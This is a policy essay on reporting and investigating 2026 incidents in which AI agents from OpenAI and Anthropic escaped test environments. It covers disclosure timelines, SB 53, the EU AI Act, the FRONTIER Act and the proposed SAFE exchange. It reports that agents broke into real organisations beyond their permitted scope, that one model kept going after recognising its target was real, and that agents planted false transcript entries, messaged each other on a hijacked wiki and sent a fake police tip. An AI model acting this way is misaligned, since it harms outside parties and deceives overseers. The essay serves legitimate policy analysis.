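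OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says it marked any redaction that was important to its conclusions. It took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR admits in a footnote that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, and deserves credit for the admission. But the NTSB does not have this worry when it investigates the FAA, because it does not need an invitation.

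### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs. It found signs of trouble on the first day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

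The cause was different from OpenAI's. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had left the test computers connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. It carried on even after recognising in its written reasoning that the company was real.

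Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so no victim was about to force the disclosure. Anthropic acknowledged that a rival's disclosure had prompted its own. This is about the best evidence from AI that sharing errors can work as its advocates hope, since within nine days of one company describing a failure, another had found related ones, stopped the tests and warned the people affected. The companies shared what they had learned through blog posts because they had no counterpart to aviation's reporting system, although a 2026 proposal called SAFE would give them one.

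Rivalry also influenced what Anthropic wrote. Its post listed ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and said they were closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. That may be right, but Anthropic is not the best judge of how it compares with its main competitor. In July Anthropic said that the conduct of one model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of ideal. The model had gone to great lengths to publish malicious software, which 15 real computers then downloaded and ran. By the time of a later report, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5's recklessness, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026).

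The later report also added a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that the July search had missed. Anthropic found the overlooked batch of records in August while preparing files for METR to examine. Bovens argued that having to answer to somebody can help an organisation learn, and here preparing for an outside review turned up an incident that an honest and very large internal search had not. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The July search had covered 141,006, and nobody outside the company could have known at the time that this was too few.

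Irregular, a contractor, could see the problem across several companies at once, much as NASA can see a hazard that affects several airlines, but it depends on those companies for business. *Addressing Recent Incidents* says Irregular waited to publish until all the customers concerned had commented, out of respect for their own processes. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic described three different ones. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", but an investigator with access to both could settle the question.

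Government testers have had accidents too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do when they have open internet access and some safety filters are off. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one routine test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Twenty visa forms and a false murder tip

Anthropic then widened its search from security tests to other situations where Claude could have reached the internet. On 9 October it published a second batch of incidents, most of them minor. Models had submitted forms they should not have, exploited simple flaws in websites, and obtained some public data without paying the usual fee.

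One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising on randomly chosen websites when it reached a page where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The model sent a message claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before any detective read it.

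Test models had also sent 20 visa applications to the State Department. All were incomplete, so officials did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The table's dates for these applications come from *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), which cites a State Department official and was published by PJ Media, a conservative site.

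| | When it happened | When the developer found it | Notice to those affected | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | The victim's announcement and OpenAI's own alert |
| Three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Visa applications | August 2025 (19) and May 2026 (one) | Late September 2026 | 8 October | Anthropic's wider search |
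| Police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic's wider search |

The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They were told about the tip 81 days after it was sent, and Anthropic had known about it for only the last nine of those days. For most of the visa forms, the wait was more than 13 months, nearly all of it before anyone at Anthropic had noticed. A law requiring companies to report incidents within a few days of discovering them would have shortened these delays very little, so companies would also need a duty to look for incidents.

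Anthropic chose to make these incidents public, and it told the agencies before it told the press. It did not name the agencies because some had asked it not to. The police and the State Department identified themselves, so the public learned the most important details from the victims.

Such cases are close to what other industries call near misses. When Anthropic reported them, the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal unit that oversees AI, responded with a public rebuke. It said companies must immediately disclose incidents, notify those affected and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional". PJ Media points out that the unit did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

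### Incidents that outsiders found

Other disclosures began with people unconnected to the developer. On 4 September, researchers reported that a swarm of agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In July, OpenAI had said that it knew of nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. The wiki takeover does not contradict that statement, but nothing in the statement would have led the public to expect it.

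Later that month, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, based on the public records of a web security service. Many of them work at Transluce, a research group that studies how AI systems behave. They concluded that agents had been using the service to get round restrictions since at least March, two months before the earliest activity previously reported. Agents had also tried to hack three providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. According to Geo News, OpenAI apologised in September for an agent's hacking of an Australian health data portal. If this was the same site, the apology came about three months after the June attempts.

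Cable and colleagues could do this work only because the agents left traces on a service whose records anyone can read. Outsiders have no similar way to discover break-ins like those at the three organisations in Anthropic's case, where the evidence was in the developer's files and on the victims' computers.

The most balanced disclosure came in the autumn, when Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each published an account of the same events. Trajectory Labs was testing how well AI agents keep to their intended behaviour. On three occasions in October, agents in the test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. They did not reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). Readers can compare the two accounts, as NASA's analysts do when two members of a crew report the same mistake. A tester also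 has little to gain from playing down an incident if the affected party will describe it anyway.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outsiders access for longer than six days. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

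OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. It is encouraging that the company included Transluce, whose researchers had publicly traced rogue agents to OpenAI only two months earlier.

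These arrangements could fix one weakness of the METR investigation, which started after the damage was done and had to rely on the data OpenAI assembled. Someone already on site in late June might have heard about the alert and asked why the test was still running.

Anthropic compares its visitors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot refuse them, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. In September, the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI, and the next day Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR, according to Infosecurity Magazine. There may have been good reasons for both decisions. Still, a company that chooses its own examiners could replace them the next year, and METR has said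 that it thinks about whether companies will invite outsiders again.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

The case for the lawsuit is that a court, unlike METR, can order OpenAI to produce documents and make its staff explain under oath why they let the test continue after the June alert. If the state wins, the court can also impose consequences. Nobody else involved has clearly had both powers. OpenAI has disclosed a lot, but it chose what to disclose and reviewed its own response.

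The argument against this lawsuit is that companies' own disclosures can be used as evidence against them. OpenAI conceded in August that it had missed early signals, which could help anyone trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed, and may advise publishing shorter reports or having lawyers hire the outside security experts, as OpenAI did. American companies often do this in the hope of keeping the experts' findings out of court. McGregor already blames companies' silence on fear of liability, and this lawsuit gives them another reason to stay silent.

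By early December the suit was less than three weeks old, too recent to show whether companies had begun to disclose less. The closest evidence comes from Massachusetts, where telling patients about errors did not increase hospitals' liability. But a state government is a much more determined opponent than an injured patient, and OpenAI cannot settle the suit with an apology and a modest payment.

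Whether a lawsuit discourages disclosure depends largely on how the authorities learned of the incident. OpenAI could not have avoided this lawsuit by staying silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, told law enforcement and found the name of an OpenAI server. Suing in such a case does little to discourage honesty. If anything, it punishes a company for failing to notice what its own agents were doing. In July, by contrast, the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic could have avoided all embarrassment by never opening its old records. If California had sued over those incidents instead, every developer would have learned that searching old records carries a legal risk.

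Regulators could treat AI companies as the FAA treats pilots, waiving penalties for honest mistakes that they report, but not for accidents. They could be lenient with a company that finds a minor incident in its own records and tells those affected within days, and reserve lawsuits for serious harm and for incidents that a company ignored or hid. The hard cases would resemble the worst of Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic found the problem itself and reported it quickly, but a model had already reached real data belonging to a company that never agreed to take part in the test. In such a case, the state could spare the developer a penalty without taking away the affected company's right to sue.

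## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about the break-ins of 2026. Yet California, where both companies are based, already required AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). State officials said it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

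Laws that require AI developers to report incidents are new. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI, and China's rule concerns illegal content more than accidents. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

### Four duties compared

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In the EU's AI Act, Article 73 requires incident reports for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 requires them for the most powerful general-purpose models.

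| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 73 | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model | Developers of similar models | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators | The European Commission's AI Office |
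| Threshold | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Set by each country | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
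| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Originally due in August 2026 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until those rules apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027.

The EU counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. New York at first planned to count only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition instead.

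California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list other developers as recipients. They will have to rely on an anonymized annual summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which a confidential report to California would not have done.

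Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

The penalties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

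### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, any one of which is enough:

1. **Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.** Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The agents copied private data from Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt.
2. **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** SB 53 reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The break-in was of the right kind but far too small.
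3. **A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI had certainly lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.** This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

The fourth clause is the hardest to dismiss because it requires no injury. METR found that some agents had tried to disguise their cheating with false entries in their transcripts. The exception for tests arguably does not apply, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot, but SB 53 does not define "materially increased catastrophic risk", so it is unclear whether the deception met that standard.

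Even so, the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Some press accounts made this look more clear-cut than it was. For example, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the threshold as deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened, which leaves out the fourth clause.

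OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the same event, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. OpenAI may not have been required to, because the EU's reporting duty applies to models on the European market, and the company never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

A lower threshold might have brought the earlier warnings to the state's attention, though it would not have made OpenAI announce the break-in sooner, because OpenAI told the public a day after connecting its agents to the attack. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using the improvised message board. If that had been reportable within 15 days, the state would have known by mid-June, about a month before the attack. The deadline for reporting the 27 June alert would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging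 Face. A deadline of two or three days would have been much more useful.

This assumes that OpenAI's staff would have recognised what they saw as an incident. In June, those on call advised that the test could continue. SB 53 also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, so an early report might only have given the state a record of a warning that nobody acted on.

### Proposals to change California's law

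Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, responded that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and it would have clarified liability for harm. It also had a broader reporting requirement than SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline. Developers would have had to report a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack would have been more likely to qualify, but lawyers could still have disputed whether it increased that risk.

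On 4 September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws also urged AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with outside verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

OpenAI had already asked for a stronger law, and was the first major AI developer to request changes to SB 53, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential data.

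This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" suggests that it would also cover some failed attacks. But it would leave out the sightings in May and June of agents that had escaped OpenAI's controls but not yet attacked anyone else. It would also leave out the false murder tip from Anthropic's model, because the model only filled in a public form. The wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* is about monitoring, so it remained unclear what developers would have to report and to whom.

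Newsom ordered a review in September, and his administration published its recommendations on 18 November. They would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to report more kinds of incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown, so officials could act on an early report. The recommendations are not law. Legislators return on 7 December and Newsom is about to leave office, so the decision will probably fall to his elected successor, Xavier Becerra.

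California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, even though the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The lawsuit relies on general law against public nuisance and unfair business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about dozens of the others, according to Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

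### The federal guidance and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government defines incidents much more broadly, but following its definition is voluntary so far. In mid-October 2026, three agencies that deal with technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central term, "super intelligence control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

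A control incident originates with an AI system, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The guidance excludes cases in which an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions on a web page.

A control near miss is an event that was not an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. On these definitions, the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May would have been at least a near miss, and agents reaching the internet without permission would probably have been an incident. Anthropic's three break-ins are harder to classify because its models had been instructed to attack a target and told they were in a simulation, so most of what they did was arguably instructed. The clearest case is the model that carried on after recognising that the company was real.

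The guidance also asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that an agent cannot easily alter, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. They can share what they learn with the three agencies. The advice on logs is especially sensible given the planted entries in OpenAI's transcripts.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure from developers, and days later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for it. But this demand is not a law, and the agencies' own guidance still leaves reporting to the developer.

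A federal duty to report incidents would require an act of Congress. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would cover developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and give them 72 hours to report. As introduced, it would count a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. The official receiving the reports would not have the power to demand documents or question staff, but a court hearing California's lawsuit can do both.

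The original bill would also have stopped states from setting their own incident-reporting requirements. In November, Trahan announced a change that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text had not appeared by the end of that month. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

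### Whether compulsory reporting changes conduct

No AI reporting law has been in force long enough to study. The closest evidence comes from laws on data breaches, in which criminals steal personal information that a company holds. Every American state requires companies to tell affected customers, but only some also require them to tell a state regulator, and those states introduced that requirement at different times.

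Aniket Kesari, a legal scholar, used those differences in the study of identity theft that Wei and Heim cite. He compared each state that adopted the duty with a weighted mix of other states whose complaint rates had previously followed a similar path. After adoption, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% relative to that mix.

That is a worthwhile reduction for a rule that mainly requires paperwork. Laws that only required companies to notify their customers had little effect, which suggests that it matters who receives a report.

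The study relies on complaints, an imperfect measure of theft because many victims never complain and some don't know how their information was stolen. States that adopt stricter laws may also be fighting fraud in other ways, and comparing them with similar states only partly accounts for this. The figures also don't show why complaints fell. Companies may have improved their security to avoid an embarrassing report, or regulators may have used the reports to help victims sooner.

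The result is even less certain to apply to AI. Data breaches are common and resemble one another, so a company knows roughly what it is trying to prevent. Incidents involving AI agents are less common and less familiar, and nobody has a count of the resulting harm like the complaints Kesari used.

A legal duty to report incidents also does not guarantee that people will report them, as American hospitals have shown. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, although reporting is voluntary. Pilots have little reason to hide these collisions. The best argument for making AI incident reports compulsory is that developers have more reason to hide incidents such as an attack by their agents on another company.

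### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for improving the state and EU laws:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
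6. Test safe harbors, which are legal promises to limit how a report can be used against the company that files it.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The events of 2026 support most of this list. Outside researchers had to use traces left on another company's service to work out whose agents had tried to hack public data providers, so better tracing would have helped. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the sighting in May and the company's handling of the June alert. Even a law requiring independent investigations would leave open who chooses the investigator. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's November report suggests that the state could assign evaluators itself.

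The seventh recommendation has the strongest support from other industries' experience. The FAA and many American hospitals had the information they needed but did not use it. SB 53 requires the state to review developers' reports but does not require anyone to check that developers have fixed the problems.

The first of four main objections to a broader duty is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. But that figure rests on the association's assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind. The reporting laws in California and New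 York apply to very few companies, and filling in California's form costs almost nothing. The expense comes from searching for incidents, as Anthropic discovered when it went through 481 million transcripts.

Overload is a more serious problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers already receive large numbers of automated alerts that people have to check. If developers had to report every attempt by an agent to get past a control, the state's emergency office could receive more reports than it could investigate, as the hospitals did. Governments could reduce the burden by requiring periodic totals for failed attempts and prompt individual reports only when an agent gets past a control, which would still include the message board case.

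Companies also fear incriminating themselves. A useful report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but does not bar the attorney general, who enforces the law, from using them. Developers therefore have the same reason to write guardedly as the waterworks that reports to an inspectorate with the power to fine it.

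Safe harbors are the usual way to encourage frank reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from an AI policy institute, recommended protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. A promise not to use the report itself as evidence would encourage developers to be frank and still let the state prove its case from other records, as the FAA can against pilots. Complete immunity for anything reported would let a developer escape the consequences of serious negligence by reporting it. GovAI's suggestion of a trial run is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies would need to report frankly.

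The remaining objection is that the thresholds are vague. Under California's "materially increased catastrophic risk" threshold, a developer has to guess what the state would think, and will usually guess in its own favour. The federal definition is also vague, because reasonable engineers could disagree about which uninstructed actions are "significant". Regulators could publish worked examples, perhaps starting with the visa forms, the police tip and the message board. California's first annual summary will give some indication of how many events developers think qualify. If it shows hardly any, SB 53 will be failing at its main purpose, which, according to Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), is to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy.

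### Protection for employees who report

A company can report only what it knows and is willing to admit. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. OpenAI had recently dropped agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

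The letter asked AI companies to commit to not punishing criticism or forbidding it by contract, and to not retaliating against employees who went public after other channels had failed. It also asked them to commit to providing an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to supporting a culture of open criticism.

SB 53 turned part of this into law. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for taking certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address them. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who report concerns monthly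 updates on what they are doing about them, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Hospital staff often stopped reporting because they never heard what happened, so the monthly updates are a good idea.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible for the law's special whistleblower protections. These cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover disclosures to journalists, so the letter's fourth request remains unmet.

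Suppose an OpenAI engineer had seen the message board in May and told the attorney general. To qualify for whistleblower protection under SB 53, the engineer would have needed a job that involved managing such risks, and reasonable cause to believe either that OpenAI had violated SB 53 or that its work posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. The state does not think even the later attack was reportable, so the engineer could hardly have argued that OpenAI broke the law by not reporting the message board. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees, but it mainly covers reports of legal violations, a limitation the letter had criticized.

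California's November recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former employees. This could matter a lot at contractors such as Irregular, whose staff may notice problems at several developers.

Whistleblowers have less protection elsewhere in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let members of the public report incidents confidentially but would not stop a developer from firing an employee who did so. A bill in Utah would have let whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in that senate and plans to introduce it again.

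## The 2026 proposal for an aviation-style reporting exchange for AI

AI companies have mostly used blog posts to disclose what their agents did, each deciding for itself how much to say and when. Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Half of the disclosures came 70 days or more after the agent's first action, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The industry's overall record is probably worse, because these figures leave out undisclosed incidents.

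On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) gives NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example to learn from. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, helped write the draft. All five companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia had launched eight days earlier.

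### What members would have to do

Membership would be open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent security researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system got into someone else's computers without permission or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and cases where an agent kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Under the draft, a company's belief that its agent was in a simulation "does not remove the duty to report it". That would cover Anthropic's three break-ins, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

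The deadlines come in stages:

- **As soon as possible:** tell the affected organisations.
- **Within 72 hours:** tell customers about any credible exposure of their data, a deadline reported by Cybersecurity Dive.
- **Within four business days:** send SAFE a confidential report.
- **Within 30 days:** publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate.
- **Within 90 days:** give an update on repairs.

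These deadlines would have changed little about the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI told the victim and the public within a day of connecting its agents to the attack. They would have mattered more in Australia, where an OpenAI agent gained access in June to non-public files on a government portal for health insurance statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

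Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitted that the company should have been much faster. He supported common reporting standards but did not commit OpenAI to a deadline. He pointed out that some governments want to hear about an incident at once, while others want a thorough analysis first. SAFE's stages are a sensible compromise because a company can send a short warning and explain the cause later.

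Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, the login details it used and the versions of the model and its safeguards. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that reviews would examine whether a supplier had undermined a safeguard the company was relying on. This is relevant to Anthropic's incidents because they arose from a misunderstanding with a contractor.

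SAFE does not appear to have started work by early December 2026. On 2 September, when Nvidia handed control of the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance has continued to grow, and the software company GitLab announced in October that it had joined, in *Building AI security in the open* (2026).

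But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft came out. If they do not join, SAFE will have the same problem as the railway version of ASRS, which most large freight companies never fully joined. They do not object to working through the Linux Foundation, since both support Akrites, its project for fixing flaws in open-source software, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*.

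### How SAFE differs from the aviation system

| | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | A neutral body representing the AI industry and other interested groups |
| Who files | Individual pilots, controllers and other staff | Mainly companies |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for organisations that choose to join |
| What it covers | Errors and hazards, but not accidents or crimes | Break-ins, data breaches and certain near misses |
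| Evidence | The reporter's own account | Detailed computer records |
| Protection | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives some penalties | Confidentiality, but no legal protection |
| What the public sees | A searchable database of selected reports, and a newsletter | Companies' preliminary reports and SAFE's recommendations, where appropriate |

Supporters of SAFE sometimes confuse ASRS with accident investigation. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software through which an agent acts is like an aircraft's flight recorder, and that experts could use its data after an accident. But flight recorders provide evidence for the NTSB, while NASA, which runs ASRS, relies on what pilots choose to write and does not want reports of accidents.

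SAFE would demand the kind of evidence the NTSB collects but rely on goodwill, as ASRS does. A pilot who reports entering the wrong altitude has usually hurt nobody, whereas a company that reports a break-in is telling SAFE about a victim who may sue.

Under SAFE, a company would file the report, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without telling the airline. The OpenAI staff who learned of the agents' message board in June would have had to go through their employer, whose managers and lawyers would have decided what to send. Independent researchers could join, but they would rarely know what had happened inside a developer.

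Companies can supply much better records than a pilot can, though. METR used the agents' transcripts to correct OpenAI's first account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, which it could not have done from employees' recollections.

Removing names will also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train the most capable models. If a report said that an unreleased model had escaped from a hacking test, readers would have only a few companies to consider. A small railway refused to join the American rail reporting system for much the same reason.

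### Who could stand in for NASA

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, once had to report himself to NASA's ASRS for entering restricted airspace. He believed he had permission because another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he writes that he trusted ASRS because it was run by a public institution with no commercial interest and no power to punish him. He objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA and gives international public institutions no role.

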